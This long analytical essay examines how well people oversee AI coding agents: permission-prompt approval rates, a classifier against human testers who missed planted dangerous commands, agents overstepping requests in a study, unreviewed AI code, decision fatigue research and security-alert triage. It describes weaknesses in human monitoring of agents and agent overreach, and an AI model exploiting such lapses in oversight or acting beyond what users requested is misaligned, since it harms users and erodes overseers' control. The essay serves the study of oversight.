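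People have done far better in a different test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and payments. Of the day's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. But they answered only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Laboratory work on rare threats would predict a higher catch rate under those conditions. Approval also varied widely among the seven actions. Only 21% of these participants let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome without having asked for it.

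For another 44 of Yan's participants, a model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. They blocked those seven actions only 53.9% of the time, so a person who makes the final decision can approve many of the actions that a classifier was right to flag. The group that saw everything blocked slightly more, which means that removing the routine prompts did not make people noticeably stricter.

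Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason for caution. It sells Claude Code, and auto mode makes the product more useful for long unattended tasks. In the same announcement, it reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. It also commissioned the study and published the results itself, without the list of commands. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which reduces the concern a little, and the gap of 75 percentage points is too large for minor design choices to explain. The classifier clearly did much better than the testers on these commands in this setting.

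The announcement also omits how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Without that number, signal detection theory can't be used to distinguish poor judgment from a habit of approving. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, their catch rate corresponds to a d' of about 0.8 and a criterion of about 1.5, which would mean they were bad at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and inclined to approve both. If they refused only 0.1%, d' would be about 2.0 and the criterion about 2.1, which would mean they could tell the difference reasonably well but approved almost everything. Clearer prompts would help in the first case, but in the second the testers would need a reason to care about the answer.

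The decline over a session is weaker evidence than the overall catch rate. Anthropic states only that the swap came "partway through each session" and does not report whether it chose the position at random. Each tester saw a single planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, and they might have missed the command on the fifth prompt too. Harder tasks may also have produced more prompts. Choosing the position at random before each session would have removed most of this problem, though testers with short sessions would still never have reached a late position. Even then, a decline could come from the number of prompts, the time spent working, or decision fatigue, if that effect exists.

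Developers working on their own projects might also catch more of what the classifier misses than the 0.6-point gain from adding a person suggests. The classifier's main weakness in March was judging whether the user had agreed to an action, which the user usually knows but a hired tester working on someone else's code can't. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it conceded in its engineering post that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

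Deciding how many actions to send to a person therefore means deciding how to use their limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful with every prompt, and finds that requiring approval for every action can be less safe than requiring it for a selection. The model uses real agent actions but a simulated reviewer, so the best number of prompts depends on how quickly that reviewer is assumed to tire.

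### What a 97% approval rate shows

Records from ordinary use cover far more decisions than any experiment, but nobody knows which of the requests were dangerous. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show how well developers catch harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A perfectly attentive developer refuses those five and approves the rest, or 99.5%. A developer who catches only 13.6% of harmful requests approves 99.9%. The first developer stops about seven times as many harmful actions, yet their approval rates differ by less than half a percentage point. Users actually refuse 3% of requests, but most of those refusals may be unrelated to danger,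 since developers also refuse commands that are merely unhelpful.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become more careless, or newer models may make fewer unwanted requests. The people who still see prompts may also differ from those who saw them in March.

Developers' accounts suggest that their attention varies with the request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. But 77% said they check more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or extra privileges, and 64% when it is unexpected. Reading every harmless request with equal care would waste time. Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, which an approval rate does not measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data from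 Anthropic in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Developers did look harder at riskier requests, but 21% still often let an agent read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, the lowest share for any of the seven. The highest was 36%, for using the internet and outside services.

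Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. Hearing about a problem seems unlikely to make people less careful, so the most likely explanation may be something the researchers couldn't measure, such as willingness to take risks.

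Claude Code users treat plans quite differently from single actions, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise requests when the format encourages it. That is plausible, since a plan is in plain language and arrives once per task. However, the button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and many people presumably press it to ask for a change. Someone who rejects a plan because it lacks a feature might still miss a dangerous command in it.

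Reading a command carefully may not reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports in which agents damaged people's files, found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. The paper gives the example of a short, routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approving the request authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only cases that ended badly, it can't show how often approval works.

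### Users who stopped the prompts

Many users had already removed most of their approval prompts before Anthropic changed the default. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules allowing programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all terminal users or only of those with allow-rules. Almost half of all users had effectively given up the check on shell commands if the percentages cover everyone, but only about a quarter had if they cover just those with rules. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

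Users also often bypassed the prompts. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. These figures are stronger evidence of a failing control than the approval rate, because they show people choosing not to review at all. The reasons are unknown, but some developers may have given up out of exhaustion, and others may run the agent in an isolated environment where prompts add little.

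Bypassed sessions and allow-rules also affect how to interpret the 97% approval rate. The people who most disliked prompts no longer answer them, and allow-rules remove the commands that users would approve anyway. The remaining prompts should therefore contain a larger share of doubtful requests than before, yet users still approve nearly all of them. The relevant baseline for auto mode is the mixture of prompts, broad rules and bypassed sessions it replaced, not a careful reviewer who reads every command, since probably only a minority of users do that.

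### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026 and whose users had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

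The comparison covers only flagged sessions, which could by itself create the difference. Each mode might have had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, but flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the seriously harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. The safety systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for example, a block by the classifier makes a session look suspicious. Anthropic does not report the number of flagged sessions or total sessions in each mode.

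Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic advised them to approve actions by hand on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice would have put the most dangerous work, where the same mistake does more damage, into the manual group. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are compatible with auto mode being safer and give some reassurance that it was not causing widespread serious harm, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

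### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Agents that work without interruption finish more code, which people are also expected to review. Developers usually submit changes as a pull request, which colleagues inspect before the changes become part of the shared program. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write.

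*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company through this change, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

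The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combined with the growth in volume, these shares show roughly where the extra work went.

| For every 100 pull requests before the mandate | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
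| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments rose by two thirds, in line with the number of reviewers, so each person wrote about as many as before. He et al. found the same for the median reviewer, who kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. The team seems to have already reached its limit for careful review. Nearly all of the additional code was merged with a silent approval or without any human review. A silent approval does not prove that the review was careless, because good code may need no comment.

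Queueing theory would predict longer waits, and careful reviews did take longer. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more pull requests went without a commented review.

Defects did not visibly increase. Reverts, in which a developer undoes an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the codebase than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results may mean that automated reviewers did the job well enough, that the models wrote better code, or that many of the earlier human reviews had caught few problems.

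But someone has to notice a defect before anyone can revert it, and fewer people were looking. Counts of reverts and quick fixes also miss security holes that nobody has exploited yet and code that will be hard to change in three years. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. That could mean the new code had more defects, but the records don't show whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones. The company could find out more by planting known defects in pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch, as SOC researchers have done with attacks.

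This was one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrank at each step towards a finished product.

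| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which AI output at each stage needs human effort before it can move to the next. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, and above one they replace each other fairly easily. The estimate is 0.25. For a single stage where code X and human effort H have equal weight, output is then

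Y = [½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a company that already produces twice as much code has little to gain from producing more unless it also adds human effort at the next stage or automates that work.

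The figures imply that reviewers have much more code to check for each decision. Lines of code grew about seven times as much as pull requests and about 13 times as much as releases. These ratios are rough, because they divide one average effect by another, and because a single generated file can add thousands of lines. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request did not double in size. Demirer and colleagues also did not measure review time, and infer the human bottleneck from how the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. The gains may also shrink because developers start more experiments that they never mean to release.

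The study provides even less evidence about defects, since its only signs of quality are ratings and downloads. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them, and a growing share of apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Poor quality would explain that, but so would a shortage of people with time to try another app, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

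## Does judgment worsen over a run of decisions?

Decision fatigue is the proposed worsening of judgment after a long run of decisions. Researchers have tested it mainly on records of people who decide similar cases all day, such as judges, nurses and doctors. Many of these records contain a pattern that looks like decision fatigue, but the effect tends to shrink in more careful comparisons.

### Parole rulings in Israel

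The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges on two Israeli parole boards made over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with two meal breaks that divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

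Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings did take more work. They took 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long. The number of cases since the break also predicted rulings better than the number of minutes did, as decision fatigue would imply, but the two rose together so closely that this is only weak evidence. The researchers did not measure the judges' mental state, and every break was a meal, so they could not separate the effects of rest and food.

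The first objection was about the order of the cases. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported in 2011 that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole whatever the judge's condition, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers, but did not report whether it was as steep.

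Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, was suspicious of the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference (d) of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. He simulated a judge who never tires or makes mistakes, sees cases in random order and has a rough time limit for each session. If the next case looks too long to finish in the time left, she takes her break first.

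Favourable rulings take longer, so this habit changes which cases come last. With 15 minutes left, she would start almost any case. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. About 36% of all cases end favourably, but only about 13% of those short enough for the last five minutes do. She then opens the next session with the long case she put off, which raises the approval rate at the start of that session. The simulated curve looked much like the real one.

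This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details of the next case in advance. When Glöckner removed the guessing from his simulation, the false decline disappeared. It returned when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis did for its graph, and let each ruling resemble the one before. His simulation shows only that time management could have produced much of the pattern.

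Two of the original researchers have since studied the same boards using new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests. The approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% as a session went on, half the decline in the original study. After adjusting for the judge, the prisoner and whether a lawyer was present, they found that each later position in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

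The new data confirm Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's point about lawyers. Prisoners in the first three positions were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer, and having one was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying these figures gives a difference in approval of only about 3 points, so lawyers explain little of the decline. Glöckner's account predicts that longer cases come early in a session, but Meier and colleagues found no sign of this. The decline remained, though smaller, when they left out the last three cases.

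A real decline still wouldn't prove that the later rulings were worse, since a denial can be correct. Meier and colleagues come closest to checking this, because they know who returned to prison. The chance of returning was about 0.9 points higher for each later position. They conclude that the extra time in prison did harm, which would make many of the late denials mistakes. But if riskier prisoners happened to come later, the same figures would mean the judges were right to refuse them. Apart from whether they had a lawyer, the prisoners' recorded characteristics did not differ noticeably by position, which favours the first explanation.

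### Ego depletion and its replacement

Danziger and colleagues took their explanation from the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and difficult choices use up a limited mental resource that rest can restore. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and both then do a second task. The theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it.

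Ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control leaves people with less of it for later tasks, has found little support in large tests. Glöckner cites a replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of d = 0.04, not significantly different from zero. The effect reported in the original parole study was about 50 times as large. He also cites an analysis of earlier experiments that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and produced estimates from −0.10 to 0.25. However, a short laboratory task may be much less draining than a day on a parole board.

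Decision fatigue doesn't depend on ego depletion, though. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan, Johnston and colleagues describe a rival account in which people can still think hard but become less willing to. They cite research in which nurses' tiredness over a working day varied with how much reward and control they felt they had, not with how much energy they had spent. On this account, a tired analyst could still investigate properly if the case seemed important enough.

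### Nurses and doctors

Allan and colleagues studied 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline, each over two shifts. For each of 3,948 incoming calls, they recorded whether the nurse referred the caller to another health professional within 12 hours. Referral was the cautious choice and the easier one, because someone else then took responsibility. The odds of a referral rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, or by about 49% from the end of one break to the start of the next. If nurses referred 78% of callers just after a break, they would refer about 84% just before the next one. The total number of calls since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

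How the helpline handled busy periods may explain part of this. When demand was high, staff put urgent calls through and queued the rest for nurses to ring back later. The analysis left out those return calls. A busy period would therefore give nurses fewer breaks and more urgent callers. Allan and colleagues adjusted for the hour of the day, but that would not fully account for hours that were busier than usual.

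Doctors' prescriptions also change over the day. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) used 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian doctors in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*. The researchers predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more of the drugs patients ask for and fewer of the preventive drugs that need some explanation.

| Drug | Predicted change | Change in odds after 15 more patients |
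|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Up | 8.7% higher |
| Opioids | Up | No significant change |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | Up | 6.3% lower |
| Statins | Down | 21% lower |
| Osteoporosis drugs | Down | 25% lower |

Three of the five predictions held, and all three results appeared again in older data from 2000 to 2003. The effect on antibiotics is small, equivalent to a rise from about 12% to 13% of consultations. The unadjusted rate rose much more, from 10% for the first patient of the day to 16.6% for the fortieth. But doctors in these records saw an average of 15 patients a day, so a doctor who reached a fortieth patient was unusually busy, either in general or that day. Maier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and several other characteristics, but people who ask for a late appointment may also differ in why they come.

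The antibiotic results differ in the largest set of records, which covers about two million consultations with 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent trend in antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections between 8:00 and 16:00. Over the same hours, the share of visits that ended in sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%, and emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Gutman and colleagues attribute these changes to decision fatigue, but they did not adjust for differences between the patients who came at different hours. Soldiers too ill to work may well go to the clinic first thing in the morning. Emergency referrals did drop after lunch, as expected if a break relieves fatigue, but sick leave hardly changed then and did not recover later in the day.

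Together, these studies have counted more referrals, fewer referrals to surgery, more antibiotics, fewer statins and less sick leave as signs of the same condition. Researchers can make almost any trend fit if they decide afterwards which choice was the easy one.

### The Swedish test

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied 231,076 calls and 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. To avoid choosing their methods to fit the results, they had a journal approve their predictions, exclusion rules and analysis before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give the urgency rating they usually gave for the caller's type of complaint, and would give higher ratings overall.

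The main comparison was between nurses on two shifts that overlapped in the early afternoon. Morning-shift nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had been there for about half an hour and had taken four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in an essentially random order, so their callers should have been similar. A second comparison was between calls just before and just after a break. The ranges in the table are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability under the model.

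| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating | Urgency rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Late in a shift, compared with early | 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 0.05 higher (0.00 to 0.10 higher) |
| Before a break, compared with after | 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 0.04 lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) |

None of the four results supports decision fatigue, and both results around breaks are in the opposite direction to the one it predicts. Andersson and colleagues calculate that each result was more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

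That ratio overstates the case against fatigue because the researchers allowed for enormous effects, with a standard deviation of 10 on an urgency scale from 0 to 4. Against such a hypothesis, a small real effect counts as evidence for no effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same late-shift result for urgency would favour fatigue by roughly 3 to 1, although the results around breaks would still count against it. The intervals are more informative, since they rule out anything like the parole effect but leave room for a small one. They also rest on far fewer calls than the headline number, at most 9,648 for the overlapping shifts and 3,794 for the breaks.

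Neither the Swedish nor the Scottish study found a clear effect of total time on shift, so their results conflict less than their titles suggest. The results do differ on breaks. The Scottish rise of 49% in the odds corresponds to a d of about 0.2, well above the Swedish interval's upper limit of 0.02. Andersson and colleagues averaged over several calls on each side of a break, which would dilute a change that builds up call by call, but probably not enough to hide one as large as the Scottish effect.

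In the same Swedish records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about 8:00, 19.3% at 18:00 and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the rating rose because the callers changed, for instance because ordinary clinics close in the evening. A study that used the time of day as a stand-in for fatigue, as Gutman and colleagues did, could have mistaken this rise for a clear effect of fatigue.

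### Telling decision fatigue from its neighbours

Even a real decline in judgment over a shift could have several causes. One is habituation, in which a person responds less and less to something that keeps recurring. It probably contributes to alert fatigue. Each cause would make errors rise with a different quantity, so to tell them apart a team needs data in which those quantities vary separately.

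| Possible cause | Errors should rise with | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | Decisions of any kind since the last break | Many or few earlier decisions, at the same hour and with the same kinds of alert |
| Habituation | Earlier alerts from the same rule | A familiar or an unfamiliar rule, after equally many decisions |
| Time pressure | Length of the queue at that moment | A long or short queue, after equally many decisions |
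| Sleep loss | Hours awake and lack of recent sleep | Rested or short of sleep, at the start of a shift |
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | A long or short watch, with few decisions in either |

Habituation is the hardest explanation to separate from decision fatigue in an alert queue, because an analyst who has made many decisions has usually seen many alerts from the same rules. An experiment could separate them by varying the number of decisions and the number of alerts from one rule independently. Half the participants would judge 20 alerts and half would judge 80, over the same number of hours, with other work filling the gaps. Within each half, some would see alerts from the chosen rule twice and others 15 times. Everyone would then judge the same test alerts from that rule, some of them real attacks. If 80 decisions lead to more errors than 20 even among people who saw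 the rule's alerts only twice, habituation to that rule can't be the reason. If only the people who saw them 15 times get worse, decision fatigue doesn't explain the decline.

The Swedish overlap controls for several of the other causes. Both groups of nurses worked at the same time of day and faced the same queue, so neither the hour nor time pressure should cause a difference between them. The morning nurses had probably got up earlier, but that would have made them more tired and an effect easier to find.

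### Alert queues

There is little evidence from security. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, none of them about security. Thirteen concern healthcare, five financial analysis and two the courts, and the other three deal with librarians, parents and a mixture of organisations. One of the financial studies is more relevant than most of the medical ones because the analysts' answers could be checked. Across 605,835 earnings forecasts, accuracy was lower when analysts made many forecasts in a day. However, analysts may begin with the companies they know best, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

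Cyber operators, whose work is closer to security, reported more fatigue after an operation, but this does not show that they made worse decisions. Detection fell late in the Air Force vigilance experiment, though that task involved more watching than deciding. Testers of a coding agent blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but the comparison was between different people. These findings do not show whether an analyst judges alerts worse late in a shift than at the start.

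Fatigue could lead an analyst to close more alerts or to escalate more of them. Closing an alert is quick, like denying parole, while escalating it hands the responsibility to someone else, like a nurse's referral. A SOC that looks for fatigue in its records should therefore decide beforehand which change would count as evidence. Otherwise, it could attribute either a rise or a fall in escalations to fatigue.

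Glöckner's argument also applies to SOCs, perhaps better than to courts, because analysts can often see what an alert is about before they open it. An analyst with ten minutes left before handover is unlikely to start a long investigation. The last alerts of the shift would then be mostly quick closures, and the escalation rate would fall even if the analyst's judgment stayed the same. A useful test therefore has to assign alerts at random.

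Many SOCs could copy the Swedish design, provided their shifts overlap. For an hour or two, the software would randomly assign alerts to analysts who are finishing a shift and analysts who are just starting one. Planted attacks would show whether their verdicts were right. If tiredness lowered the catch rate by a tenth of a standard deviation, the upper end of the Swedish range, the rate would fall from 85% to about 81%. The SOC would need about 1,700 planted attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

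## Field studies of how analysts handle alerts

Researchers who can't plant attacks in a working queue can interview analysts, take jobs beside them, or count the alerts in a SOC's own logs. These methods cover ordinary working days, which a laboratory can't reproduce, but the samples are small because SOCs guard their data and choose whom to admit. For *Bringing the Security Analyst into the Loop*, researchers spent four days in two SOCs and shadowed six analysts.

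### Two kinds of harmless alert

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, including analysts, engineers and managers. Five of the SOCs monitored networks for outside customers, and five were in the UK. The researchers used existing contacts to approach senior staff, who arranged access to their teams. Managers whose SOCs were in serious trouble might well have declined to take part.

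The study started from a disagreement between academics, who generally assumed that false positives were a significant problem, and SOC staff, who had not considered them one in an earlier set of interviews. In the new survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming, but they were almost evenly divided on whether intrusion detectors were inadequate.

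A possible explanation from the interviews is that people use "false positive" for two different things. One interviewee described a detector that flags outdated versions of Java. Its alerts are always correct, but many companies run outdated Java, so it produces many alerts that nobody intends to act on, which are called benign triggers. The same interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database, which is a false positive in the strict sense.

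The 99% in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst's description of their own SOC. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the alerts in that 99% were benign triggers. An interviewee from a different SOC said that benign triggers were very common, but neither of the two had counted. Survey respondents gave very different figures. One reported that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. The 99% is therefore better read as an expression of frustration than as a rate to use in planning.

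The distinction still matters because the two kinds of alert need different remedies. A more accurate detector would raise fewer false positives, but even a perfect one would report every outdated copy of Java. To dismiss that alert, someone has to know that the company has decided to keep the old version.

### Knowledge that isn't in the alert

Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues how they use knowledge of their customers. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company until someone looked up the two firms and learned that the customer had recently bought the other. Another analyst checks where a customer is based before judging its traffic, because the team was once misled by a network that went silent on Fridays, which were not working days there.

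Often the person who can explain an alert works outside the SOC. One team saw a surge of unfamiliar network traffic and asked the networking staff, who sat next to them but didn't know what it was. The traffic came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling either group. Analysts who monitor outside customers see only the data those customers agree to share. At one SOC that did government work, some network diagrams were classified, so analysts might never see the layout of the network they were defending.

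Missing knowledge affects what analysts escalate. Interviewees said that providers with outside customers tend to report anything suspicious, partly because they fear looking incompetent or being fined. In signal detection terms, they use a low criterion. The customer's staff then have to weed out the harmless cases. An analyst at an in-house SOC could instead ask the manager, who sat three feet away.

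Alahmadi and colleagues did not check whether analysts were right to dismiss the alerts they described. A company's working hours or a recent merger can be a convincing explanation for an alert without being its true cause, so these accounts show how analysts reason but not how often that reasoning leads them to dismiss a real attack.

### Four years of alerts at one research centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts generated between April 2018 and July 2022 by a network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. They also had the SOC's investigation reports on successful attacks, 11 of which occurred during that period.

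The SOC received an average of about 134,700 alerts a day up to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020 on, after it had improved its rules. The paper gives these averages as 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and later authors repeat this as a range, but individual days varied much more. The counts leave out alerts from other tools, such as those that monitor individual computers.

In the second period, a router handled 45% of the alerts by automatically blocking their sources, which left about 13,800 a day for the SOC's nine members. Even at three minutes each, those would take 86 eight-hour shifts a day, so the team can't have opened most of them individually. The logs don't record what analysts did with the alerts.

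With help from two SOC analysts, Yang and colleagues sorted the second period's alerts by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

These are shares of all the alerts the monitor raised, including those that never reached people. The router had already handled all the identified attack attempts and about a third of the benign triggers. Of the alerts left for people, roughly 57% were benign triggers and 43% were unexplained.

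The 49% also reflects some peculiarities of this SOC. Outside testers hired to probe the centre's defences caused 2.7 million of the benign triggers, mostly during a few weeks in early 2022. Another 2.6 million were notices that the monitor's own logging had failed, which many SOCs would not call security alerts. Without these two groups, benign triggers would be about 20% of the remaining alerts. However, the researchers counted an alert as benign only when they had clear evidence, so some of the unknown alerts were probably also benign.

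The 0.01% figure is even less stable. The 1,114 alerts behind it came from three attacks. One attack, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines, produced 1,101 of them. The other two produced 13 in total, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts. The share of alerts that signal a real attack therefore depends heavily on how many alerts each intruder triggers, which is very few when the intruder is careful.

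One of those 13 alerts shows that an alert can stand out even in a very long queue if its rule hardly ever fires for any other reason. The SOC's network alerts had earlier missed someone using a hijacked account to mine cryptocurrency, so the team wrote a rule for it. When an insider later started mining, the monitor raised one relevant alert on a day with 24,921 alerts, and the SOC caught it.

Sorting the alerts took a lot of manual work because much of the necessary knowledge had never been written down. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, which made attempts on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking router and never documented. Other suspicious scans came from web crawlers and from scanners that other departments ran without telling the SOC.

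### Attacks that the alerts did not reveal

The SOC did not find 4 of the 11 successful attacks through network alerts. Users noticed two, and other tools or outside parties revealed the other two. In most of these cases, the intruder entered through a legitimate account and then did things that would barely stand out on the network, such as stealing a few passwords or sending a small number of phishing emails. Even a well-rested analyst with an empty queue would have missed these attacks, because there was no useful alert to read.

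The database attack shows a different kind of delay. The first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, and an analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server at 7:11. Of the 91 attacks since 2002 with a recorded hour of discovery, the most were found between 8 and 10 in the morning, although more attacks began outside working hours than during them. The SOC runs around the clock but has fewer people at night, so understaffing or tiredness among night staff could explain the pattern. Users and administrators also tend to report problems during the day.

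These figures don't give a catch rate, because the 11 attacks are only those that somebody eventually discovered. Yang and colleagues accept that the 3.4 million unexplained alerts may include signs of others. The centre is also unusual because researchers from around the world can connect to parts of its network, which makes a suspicious login harder to recognise than it would be at a bank.

### Bored at fifteen events a day

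Logs and interviews leave out much of what a shift is like, so a team of computer scientists and an anthropologist trained students in fieldwork and had them take jobs as analysts. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, by Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, describes the first two months at two corporate security operations centers (SOCs) and one university SOC.

One of the corporate SOCs watched about 350,000 devices with 22 analysts, who worked ten-hour shifts four days a week. An analyst called the pilot took alerts from the main queue and had three minutes for each. Alerts that needed longer went to a second queue, where a co-pilot investigated them in depth. The two analysts swapped roles every two hours. At the other corporate SOC, software closed low-severity tickets that no analyst had claimed within seven days. Such a rule limits the backlog but also closes some tickets that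 nobody has read.

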